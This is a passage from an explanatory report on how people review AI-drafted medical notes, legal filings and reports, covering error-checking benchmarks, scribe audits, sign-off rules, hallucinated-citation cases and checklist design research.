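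The best of the eleven systems, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, all eleven found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. The traffic lights that helped physicians in the trial described earlier also combined assessments from different models.

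All seven undetected errors were omissions. One paper was missing its statements about preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study) and whether it reported every measure, and no system checked for them.

Chance doesn't explain why all eleven systems missed those seven errors. If every error had been equally hard and the systems had missed errors independently, all eleven would have missed a given error with a probability of about 1 in 6,500. Some errors were clearly hard for every system, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument about redundant safety channels would predict. A checklist item such as "Does the paper say whether it reports every measure?" might have exposed one of the seven, but Litvak did not test whether giving the systems a checklist would help.

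The benchmark did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell from the 71 how useful the best system would be to an editor. That system made 512 comments, or 51 per paper. Some of the others may have identified real faults in the original papers, and some were probably wrong. Checking a paper's 51 comments would take about two and a half hours at three minutes each, the time Lijo allowed for a lookup. An editor who wanted all 93 errors would have to read the 3,641 comments from all eleven systems, though many are presumably duplicates.

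The scores are also approximate. An AI model classified which comments matched a planted error. Litvak checked only some of these classifications and did not verify all 100 errors by hand. No one knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

### An audit of three note-taking tools

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the audit behind the 31% figure for faulty notes mentioned earlier, is the most thorough test of AI as a checker. It examined three commercial tools that listen to a medical consultation, or read a transcript, and write the note for the clinician to sign. The team ran the same 142 consultations through all three tools, though one consultation produced a note from only one of them. Of the 142, 57 were recorded British consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were American, and the team wrote the other 40. One tool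 wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note eleven times for a different kind of error each time, such as a wrong dose or an omission, and a twelfth time for anything else. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

Two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then read the full note and transcript for each candidate, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so at all. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates, or about one in ten. Because several searches could find the same error, the team estimates that the 618 candidates represent about 265 distinct errors.

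Of the notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one upheld error. The rates for the three tools were 21%, 40% and 42%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the tools, partly because they received the consultations in different ways. Two tools described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. This error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

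The tools had no patient records, and some invented a patient's name or sex or the date of an event. Without those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The share also applies only to this mix of consultations and leaves out any error that all twelve searches missed.

The team then tested how much the result depended on the reviewers' instructions. It took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same evidence and settings. The new instruction was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, even if it was minor or arguable.

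| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the wording of the instruction raised the share of candidates upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Every verdict that changed went from rejected to upheld. Adding the second reviewer and the tiebreak made almost no difference, and the choice of model had a somewhat larger effect than that. An AI checker can be just as sensitive to other parts of its prompt, as Lijo's reviewer was to the error rate it was given.

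Neither instruction produces the true rate, because the two apply different standards. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of candidate cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Such a mistake is worth fixing, but a reviewer told to reject whatever it can will usually find a reason to reject the case.

The strict panel also upheld a larger share of the candidate errors that it could settle by comparing two pieces of text. It upheld 32.2% of candidates involving wrong doses or measurements but only 6.1% of omissions. Another AI pass examined 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed about two-thirds of the rejections to judgments that the missing fact was unimportant or did not belong in the note. In another quarter, the panel had found the fact elsewhere in the note. The pass marked three rejections as wrong, but a physician on the team agreed with the panel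 on all three.

If a pre-filled checklist for these notes had included the item "No errors needing correction", Claude Opus 5 would have ticked it for 72% of the 115 notes with the strict instruction and about 3% with the lenient one. The clinician confirming the list would see the same item in both cases, and probably wouldn't see which instruction the model had been given.

### What a person adds by confirming

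A person who confirms a pre-filled checklist can dismiss the software's false alarms and find errors it missed. Dismissing false alarms should be easier, because the software points to the passage. In the note-taking audit, two clinicians separately judged samples of candidate errors that the panel had upheld or rejected, without knowing which were which. They called 45 of the 46 candidates genuine errors, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues point out that nearly all the candidates may have been real errors, or that clinicians may tend to agree when asked to check a flagged error.

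A reviewer can find extra errors only by looking beyond what the software flagged. Suppose the software catches 71 of 100 errors, like the best system in Litvak's benchmark, and a reviewer working alone would catch 34%, as in the earlier invented example. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the software's, the reviewer finds about 10 of the remaining 29. If the misses are highly dependent, the reviewer finds about 5, according to the nuclear analysts' formula. A reviewer who reads only what the software flagged finds none, so the signed list catches no more errors than the unsigned one.

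None of these studies measured how well people confirm a checklist that an AI has filled in. The closest is a second experiment by Skitka, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs with the same kind of fallible aid. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation. Some were also told during training that they must verify each one.

Neither measure significantly reduced the number of wrong recommendations that students followed, and neither did adding a second crew member, who also had to do arithmetic as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Students who had learned about these specific errors and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. A box marked "verified by", or a space for a second signature, may have about as little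 effect as the word on the screen.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from those who see it and defer to the machine anyway. These two groups need different remedies. A checklist item that requires evidence can get a reviewer to open the source, but a reviewer who defers may still decide that the software must know better. Having reviewers answer before they see the software's answer, as in one design Buçinca and colleagues tested, would at least record any disagreement.

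The reviewer would have to reach an answer from the source before seeing the software's for the confirmation to be an independent check. If the software supplies a quotation with its tick, the reviewer can confirm that the quotation supports the tick, but cannot tell from the quotation whether the rest of the record contradicts it. Software could fill in the items it can settle by direct comparison and leave the rest blank for the reviewer, much as Linskens and colleagues left irreversible steps to the pilots.

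It also helps if the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A clinician who took a telephone call knows that there was no examination, and may remember an answer that the microphone didn't pick up. A colleague with only the recording and the note has the same evidence as the software and could easily repeat its mistakes.

An employer could test all this by planting wrong ticks in some pre-filled checklists and counting how many of the planted ticks and how many of the correct ones reviewers reject.

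## Sign-off rules and records of how AI drafts are reviewed at work

Health services and courts have mostly dealt with AI errors by holding one person responsible for any mistakes in the finished document, such as the clinician who approves a note or the lawyer who signs a brief. The rules usually specify who must check the draft but are vague about how. Hospitals, courts and survey researchers have also begun to collect records of what people do with AI drafts. Most of these records count edits, opinions or public failures, so they need careful interpretation to show anything about the errors reviewers catch.

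### What "verify" means for AI medical notes

Fox and colleagues found errors in about three out of ten notes written by AI scribes, which are note-taking tools. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents that bear on their use. Only 13 deal with AI scribes directly, and the rest cover related matters such as privacy, medical devices and professional conduct. In those 13, the main safeguard is the clinician's check, which the issuing bodies describe in different ways. The table shows four of them. A dash means Atiku quotes nothing specific on that point.

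| Issuing body | What the check consists of | Errors to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Australasian Institute of Digital Health | Confirming that the information is "true, accurate, and complete" | – |
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Taking responsibility for the summary's "quality and accuracy" | Invented diagnoses, treatment steps added or left out, confused words such as "medication" and "mediation" |
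| Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario | Reviewing the note for accuracy before it enters the record | Invented content that spreads if nobody corrects it |
| Hywel Dda University Health Board, Wales | – | Reversals, such as "does" for "does not" |

NHS England also warns that reviewers may come to rely too much on the tool. In its general advice on AI, Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI text before it goes into a patient's record.

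Atiku points out that standards like these don't specify whether the clinician should compare the note with their memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's own confirmation. Playing back a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes, while reading the note and trying to remember the conversation might take one. A clinician who relies on memory could well notice a reversed "does not", but would probably miss an omission if they had forgotten the same thing. Few of the documents specify how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should make time for it.

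Ontario's privacy commissioner does the most to make the check visible. The commissioner wants the software to flag content that nobody has reviewed and block its disclosure until somebody has. This should keep a note from entering the record unread by accident. But a busy clinician could still clear the flag without reading the note, and the record would look the same as if they had read it.

Any list of errors to look for may also go out of date. An English testing centre found errors in the summaries from every product it tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. Clinicians who have learned a tool's usual errors may therefore look for the wrong ones after an update.

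Atiku calls this arrangement a "drafting fiction". The AI's text counts as a draft until a clinician approves it, after which it counts as the clinician's own record. Atiku thinks the convention is useful but depends on checks that the guidance neither defines nor provides time for.

The analysis has some limits. Atiku coded the documents alone, and dropped 344 of 714 initial codings after rereading the sources. The search also left out advice from bodies such as the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, because they have no regulatory authority over doctors. Their advice may include more practical instructions. Official documents also can't show what clinicians do in practice.

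### Florida's rule on citations

The AI error that embarrasses courts most is the invented case. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida changed what people represent to a court when they sign a filing (*In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Signers already represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. They now also represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

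The amendment took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. If the statement is false, a judge can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond.

The new wording does not mention AI. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had ordered people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The state's highest court called these orders reasonable but thought they had created a patchwork, so it replaced them with one rule and barred lower courts from adding requirements. Filers no longer need a separate AI certificate because their ordinary signature certifies that the filing is accurate. This is simpler, but filers no longer have to stop and think about AI in particular. The court cites no evidence about whether the certificates had made anyone check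 more.

The rule is strict because its statement about authorities, unlike its statement about good grounds, is not limited to what the signer knows. Read literally, it means that a lawyer who looked up 25 citations and overlooked one fake has still made a false representation, although the judge may decide not to punish it. Florida therefore prescribes the result but lets the signer choose how to achieve it.

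New York's rule, Part 161, requires people who plan to use AI to understand what it can and can't do, as well as to ensure that their papers are accurate and cite no fictitious authority (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). A judge can look up a citation but can't easily check what a filer understood about the tool.

Florida's opinion does not define "accurately cited". It could mean that the volume and page are right, or that the case supports the point. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief that cited only real cases but described them inaccurately. After learning that quotations in the brief did not exist, a lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had a written policy and had given AI training to over 200 staff, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The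 lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally, but the firm was not sanctioned.

### Two legal lists, sorted by kind of check

Florida's four representations work like a short checklist that each person answers with one signature. A second example comes from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists four kinds of AI mistake in legal work and what catches each. The table sorts the items from both lists by whether they concern existence, accuracy, completeness or judgment.

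| List | Item | Kind of check | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Signer has read the document | None of the four | Signer's word |
| Florida | There are good grounds for it | Judgment | Signer's knowledge and belief |
| Florida | Its purpose is not delay | None of the four | Signer's word |
| Florida | Authorities exist | Existence | Look them up |
| Florida | Authorities are accurately cited | Accuracy | Open them |
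| Free Law Project | Fake citation | Existence | Free lookup tool |
| Free Law Project | Real case that does not support the point | Accuracy | Careful reading of the case |
| Free Law Project | Case that a court has overturned or set aside | Accuracy | Citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Free Law Project | Needless concession or dropped argument | Judgment, partly completeness | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

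The lists barely cover completeness. Only the last item touches on it, and a reviewer would have to know the earlier filings to notice that the draft had dropped an argument. Neither list includes a check for important cases the draft omits.

Checklist items on whether a cited case exists are the easiest to answer and to automate. The Free Law Project's tool for developers matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. This reduces one of the burdens in the verification-value paradox, but a match shows only that the case is real, so someone still has to read it. A page of confirmed citations could also make the reviewer more lenient about the argument, as the disclosure checklist did with the Dutch auditors.

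Hicks describes recent testing by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. If better models seldom invent cases, more of the remaining errors will be ones that take a careful reader or an experienced lawyer to catch, and checklists help least with those. The Free Law Project builds the lookup tool and is developing a citator, so it has an interest in the mistakes that tools can catch, but Hicks openly describes what the tools miss. Neither list comes with a test of whether it helps people find more errors.

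### What a signature changes

An attestation establishes who is responsible, which can give the signer a selfish reason to check. In the earlier example based on Lijo's numbers, a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error lost 600 minutes. A reviewer who bore only 60 of those minutes had a break-even error rate of 45%. Suppose that one escaped error in ten leads to a sanction for the signer equivalent to losing a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes. The reviewer's expected loss from an escaped error rises by 240 minutes to 300, and the break-even rate falls to 27/300, or 9%. Checking is then worth the reviewer's time if one draft in ten contains an error.

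However, if only one escaped error in a hundred leads to the sanction, the expected loss is 84 minutes and the break-even rate is 32%. The signature therefore has little value unless someone is likely to find the error. In court, the other side has a strong incentive to look up the citations. No opposing party checks a medical note, and years may pass before anyone relies on the incorrect line.

People have also hoped that signing a form makes the signer more honest. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people gave more honest answers if they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In their field experiment, car insurance customers who signed before reporting their mileage declared about 10% more miles than those who signed afterward, though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government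 agencies began to move the signature line to the top of their forms.

In 2020 Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including all five original authors, failed to replicate the finding. Signing first had no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a direct repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235. A year later the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 20,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the original paper in September 2021.

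The failed replications concern where people sign, so they don't show that signing has no effect. They also concern honesty about facts that people already knew. A lawyer who signs a brief with an invented case probably believes that the case exists, so a reminder to be honest is little use. That lawyer needs a reason to look it up, and a plain instruction may not provide one. In Skitka's experiment, students who had been told to verify every recommendation followed about as many wrong ones as students who hadn't been told to.

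### Thirty-one physicians and 7,545 notes

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, gives some idea of what people face when they sign off on AI drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The tool drafted 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate about 20 drafts for errors, but most rated fewer, for a total of 356 ratings.

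Physicians looked for four kinds of error. One was accidental inclusion, where the note misstates something said during the visit or attributes it to the wrong person. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Kind of error | Notes with the error | Rated 4 or 5 for possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
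| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The physician found no errors worth scoring in about two-thirds of the notes, but 19 notes (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One of these notes told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Milder errors included recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Omissions were the most common error, but fabrications were more often serious (22% of fabrications, compared with 11% of omissions), although these percentages are based on small numbers.

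If the 356 notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error. They may not have been, since the physicians were early adopters and some rated many more notes than others. The ratings also reflect only what physicians noticed, because they rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, without systematically comparing the draft with a recording. If a physician had forgotten something that the draft also left out, the note counted as complete. Fox and colleagues, who had transcripts, found a similar overall rate of faulty notes, but they used different tools and a different standard, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

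The vendor also supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. They may still have checked those notes. If two-thirds of drafts had little wrong with them, careful physicians could have signed far more than 15% without changing a word.

Taylor and colleagues did not match the ratings to the edits, so the pilot can't show whether the unedited notes were the good ones. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. That number would be zero if physicians left only sound drafts unedited.

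Individual physicians changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. The amount of editing is a poor measure of how well they reviewed. Restoring a missing "not" changes about 0.3% of a 300-word note and may be the most important edit of the day, while a physician who dislikes the AI's style can rewrite half the note and leave a wrong dose in it. Biro's primary care physicians similarly edited replies to patients but left the planted error in.

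Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking over time the share of notes that physicians leave unedited or edit heavily. A rising share of unedited notes could mean that physicians have stopped reading the drafts, or that the tool has improved. A hospital could tell which by having someone rate a fresh sample of drafts at the same time.

### What clinicians change

The content of the edits gives a closer view of the errors. At the University of California, Irvine, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and recorded one or more topics for each edit.

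| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Plain words swapped for medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% |

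Most of the editing therefore concerned clinical content, not style. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug from the meaningless "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Others corrected a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or changed "due to" to "likely due to".

These edits shouldn't be counted as errors caught, because Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts were wrong or the final notes right, and they had neither the recordings nor the clinicians' reasons. Some edits added specialist detail that the draft lacked, and the study can't show whether that detail had come up in the conversation. In one note, a clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease, with a suspected drug rash after a negative blood test. The draft may have been a fair account of what the clinician thought during the visit.

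The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't be used to estimate how often they edit. The eight coders agreed only moderately about which labels applied. The broad finding that clinical facts outnumber matters of style seems reliable, but the exact percentages seem less so.

Guo and colleagues recommend that clinicians learn a fixed routine for reviewing drafts instead of just being told to review them. The routine would prioritize drug names and doses, details of tests and procedures, patient identifiers, and how certain the note sounds about a diagnosis. This is close to a checklist, and far more specific than "true, accurate, and complete". But it is based on the changes clinicians already make. Errors that everybody overlooks are never edited, so a list built from edits will tend to cover what reviewers notice anyway. Finding the other errors would require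 comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings.

### Drafts that clinicians used and drafts they discarded

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford study that built an AI checker to find easy-to-miss errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. To judge each draft, the checker also read up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. The researchers ran it on 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded 1,438.

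The checker found an average of 0.27 errors in drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The obvious faults showed the largest reductions in the used drafts, where incomplete answers were 8 percentage points less common, lack of empathy 4 points, and data from the wrong patient 2.4 points. A few subtler faults were more common in the used drafts. Failure to direct the patient to more urgent care was 1.1 points more common, wrong use of a clinical guideline 0.9, missing advice about when to seek help 0.4, and missing alternative diagnoses 0.3.

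Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, in which clinicians reject drafts with visible flaws and let subtle omissions through. It is plausible and fits the way Biro's physicians missed the signs of ketoacidosis, but the evidence for it is very weak. One draft in 132 is 0.76 of a percentage point, so each increase amounts to fewer than two drafts and could be due to chance.

The labels are also unreliable. A physician reviewed 100 of the messages and found errors in 57, while the checker found errors in 36. Fewer than half of the errors the checker reported matched ones the physician found. If the checker is worse at spotting subtle omissions than wrong names, it would undercount the omissions, which are the errors at issue here, in both used and discarded drafts.

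Even the large overall difference does not show that clinicians were catching errors. The checker found no fault with 1,263 drafts, and clinicians used at most 132 of them, so they discarded at least 1,131 drafts that seemed fine. Many clinicians probably never read the draft or preferred to write their own reply. The error counts also cover only the drafts, so they would not show whether a clinician corrected a faulty one before sending it.

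### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, sampled to match the population. In response to an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results, 890 people gave a usable answer. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

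Respondents interpreted "check" in their own way, so those figures may be less reassuring than they seem next to the detection rates in experiments. Only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with another source, such as a search engine, a website or a human expert, though more may do so. Some described reading the answer through and looking further if something seemed off, and 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues note that this approach can miss well-hidden errors because they never look suspicious.

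People's reasons for not checking also appear in the earlier models. Some used AI only for things that did not matter. Others checked at first but stopped as they came to trust it. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." In Lijo's model, each of these reasons can be sensible if the belief behind it is true.

Respondents also reacted to sample notices like those that appear beside AI output. They liked reminders to check the results more than reminders that AI makes mistakes, and several wanted to know how to check, quickly if possible. These preferences don't show whether people would act on the notices. The survey covered the general public, including people who use AI for fun, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for lawyers or doctors. One respondent said their employer required staff to check every response, and described complying by running the suspicious ones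 through another tool.

### Errors that became public

Errors that reach a courtroom are the best documented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. A few entries concern alleged but unconfirmed AI use. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

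*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell that year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

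The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May, so it gained 879 in about six months. If decisions arrived evenly during the second quarter, only about 700 of those were new, and the other 180 or so were older decisions that Charlotin found late. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably also rise as he finds more decisions.

Most of the cases involve people who represented themselves, though Hicks counts more than 800 with licensed lawyers. In a British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their teams. Lee warns that this does not establish which group errs more often, since nobody knows how many filings each group made with AI. The two collections are not comparable because Lee includes suspected and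 disputed cases.

Court decisions record only the failures of review, so they can't show how often it works. If courts noticed every faulty filing that reached them, the 376 cases in the third quarter could mean that filers had caught 99% of about 37,600 faulty filings, or half of about 750. The count also includes a disproportionate number of citations to nonexistent cases, because a judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist. A brief that omits the best argument will hardly ever lead to a decision about AI.

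Consultancies have had similar failures, with more people able to stop them. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the federal employment department a report on the system that automatically penalises people who miss their welfare obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

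At least two organisations could have checked the references before publication, but each may have assumed that the other had done so. An outsider with the right knowledge later found the problem. Anyone could have exposed the fake works by looking up each reference, even without expertise in welfare law, but that check would not have shown whether the recommendations should stand. In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* reported a similar embarrassment at another large firm.

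Scandals come to light by luck, so auditing documents gives a fairer measure. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 citations in 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them in their checks. All of these papers had authors who put their names to the work, and many also had editors and referees.

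An audit on that scale is possible because software can look up references, but nobody can yet automate the check for a misread case or a missing scan.

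## How the wording of items decides what reviewers examine

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted hospital discharge summary has to go back to the patient's notes to find that it has left out a scan, and the wording of the checklist affects whether the doctor does. For example, the doctor can answer the item "Medications accurate: yes/no" without opening the medication chart, because a list of plausible drugs at plausible doses looks accurate. The table shows five features that make an item easier or harder to answer without checking the records.

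| Feature | Easier to answer without looking | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | "Doses checked: yes/no" | "Dose: ___ mg" |
| Subject | "Medications" | "Each drug changed during the stay" |
| Where the answer is | In the draft as well as the chart | Only in the chart, such as the date of the order |
| Work of reporting a problem | "No" opens a comment box and "yes" does not | The same entry either way |
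| Place in the list | Last of twenty | First |

A reviewer who has to enter a dose can copy it from the draft, so an open-answer item should also require something that only the source contains. The effort of reporting a problem matters too, because Beck and colleagues found that people flag fewer errors when each flag means extra typing.

### Blank boxes and yes-or-no answers

Some review forms list the parts of a document, and the reviewer ticks any that contain an error. If the box for "allergies" is blank, the allergy information may be correct, or the reviewer may have been unsure or never considered it. Survey researchers have the same difficulty with "tick all that apply" questions.

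Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared questions that asked people to tick all the options that applied with questions that required a yes or no for every option. They randomly assigned Washington State University students to one of the two formats and asked about topics such as the sports teams they followed and the things they owned. Across 16 comparisons, students marked an average of 4.1 options in the tick-all format and 5.0 in the yes-or-no format. The yes-or-no format took about two and a half times as long in the web surveys, which recorded response times.

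Smyth and colleagues think having to answer for each option made students consider it more carefully. Clicking "no" took some of the extra time, but probably not all of it. Students who were quick with the tick-all lists also favoured options near the top. On eight of the ten questions whose options were shown in both the original and the reverse order, quick students were significantly more likely to tick an option when it was among the first three than when it was among the last three. Slower students showed this pattern on only one question.

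The slower students also ticked more options than the quick ones (5.6 against 3.7), which Smyth and colleagues take as another sign of careful thought. But ticking more boxes takes longer, so the extra ticks may be why those students were slower.

A British experiment found a bigger difference between the formats but less evidence that careful thought explained it. In *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) asked adults which of eight measures would reduce poverty. On average, 36% endorsed each measure on a tick-all list, compared with 61% when they had to say yes or no. For stronger trade union rights, the share rose from 5% to 26%. Even people who spent longer than average on the tick-all list chose only 3.7 measures on average, compared with 5.3 for people answering yes or no. Quick answerers were no more likely than slow ones to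 choose only from the top half of the list.

Nicolaas and colleagues then interviewed 37 people about how they had reached their answers. Almost all the careless answers to the poverty questions were "yes", and undecided people also tended to say "yes". The extra endorsements may therefore come partly from people taking the easy answer.

If "yes" means the draft is fine, careless and undecided reviewers would pass it. Changing "Doses match the chart" to "Any dose differs from the chart" would turn a careless "yes" into a false alarm, which somebody would at least investigate. But reviewers might soon learn to answer "no" just as carelessly. A third answer, such as "could not confirm", would give undecided reviewers an honest option. However, when Smyth and colleagues tried a neutral or "don't know" option on two questions, it drew nobody away from "yes".

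Reading the items aloud to a colleague might change the answers too. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that yes-or-no questions worked about the same by telephone as on the web, but people in the British experiment said "yes" more often by telephone than online.

Other studies of the two formats differ on the size of the effect. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* puts the gap at 3 to 24 percentage points when each option is a separate question, and reports that the Pew Research Center now prefers yes-or-no questions as a matter of policy. Neither Smyth's study nor the British one could check whether people's answers were true, and their questions were about things people already knew or had opinions about, whereas a reviewer has to look something up. The two studies therefore don't show that a reviewer's answers will be right, but they are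 a good reason to require an answer to every item, because a blank then shows that the reviewer skipped it.

### Specific items and general warnings

According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, White and colleagues (2010) had nurses double-check outpatient chemotherapy in a realistic simulation, using two different checklists. Very specific items helped the nurses detect some types of error better than general warnings did, but there was no significant difference for mistakes in programming the infusion pump.

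Specific wording probably helps most when the check is a comparison. Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes two tasks that people call "double checking": comparing prepared drugs with a prescription, which takes attention, and noticing that the prescription itself is wrong, which takes critical thinking. A checklist item can tell a doctor to compare the dose in a discharge summary with the dose in the chart, but if the summary repeats a chart dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys, the two will match and the item will pass.

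General items also tend to combine several questions. *ESTRO guidelines for developing questionnaires in survey-based radiation oncology research* advises asking one thing at a time, in 20 words or fewer, and avoiding absolute words such as "all". The item "Medications accurate" is short, but it covers the name, dose and timing of every drug, and which drugs the patient should stop taking. A doctor who has checked only the names may feel justified in ticking it.

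### How much design advice anyone has tested

At the end of their cockpit study, Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer a checklist item with the setting itself, such as the flap angle, instead of "set" or "checked", and touch or point to the control while answering. They also recommend putting the most critical items near the start of a list, so that the crew is more likely to finish them before an interruption.

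This is sensible advice, but it came from watching flights, interviewing 15 airline pilots and reading accident and incident reports, not from testing different checklists on different crews. Degani and Wiener recount that Wiener told investigators of the 1987 Detroit crash that he knew of no human factors research on checklist design. The two later searched American and Western European databases and found none either.

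Medicine has borrowed much of its advice on checklist design. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* takes its design recommendations from aviation guidelines and several branches of medicine, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence. In *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations*, every expert interviewed thought it crucial to keep checklists short. One warned about colleagues, often inexperienced, who keep asking for additions to a list that already works.

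Burian, Clebone and colleagues (2018), in *More Than a Tick Box*, offer the fullest framework, which follows a medical checklist through five stages:

1. Having the idea for it.
2. Deciding on its content and design.
3. Testing and validating it.
4. Introducing it and training people to use it.
5. Evaluating and revising it, and possibly retiring it.

*More than a tick box* (2018) traces complaints of checklist fatigue to causes such as poor design, duplication of other safety checks and a bad fit with the way people work. For instance, a doctor might resent comparing every discharge prescription with the chart if a hospital pharmacist already does so. AHRQ PSNet's short notice of the article calls it a commentary and describes the evidence for checklists' effectiveness as mixed. The article's framework is therefore expert opinion, though it includes a stage for replacing opinion with evidence.

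| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
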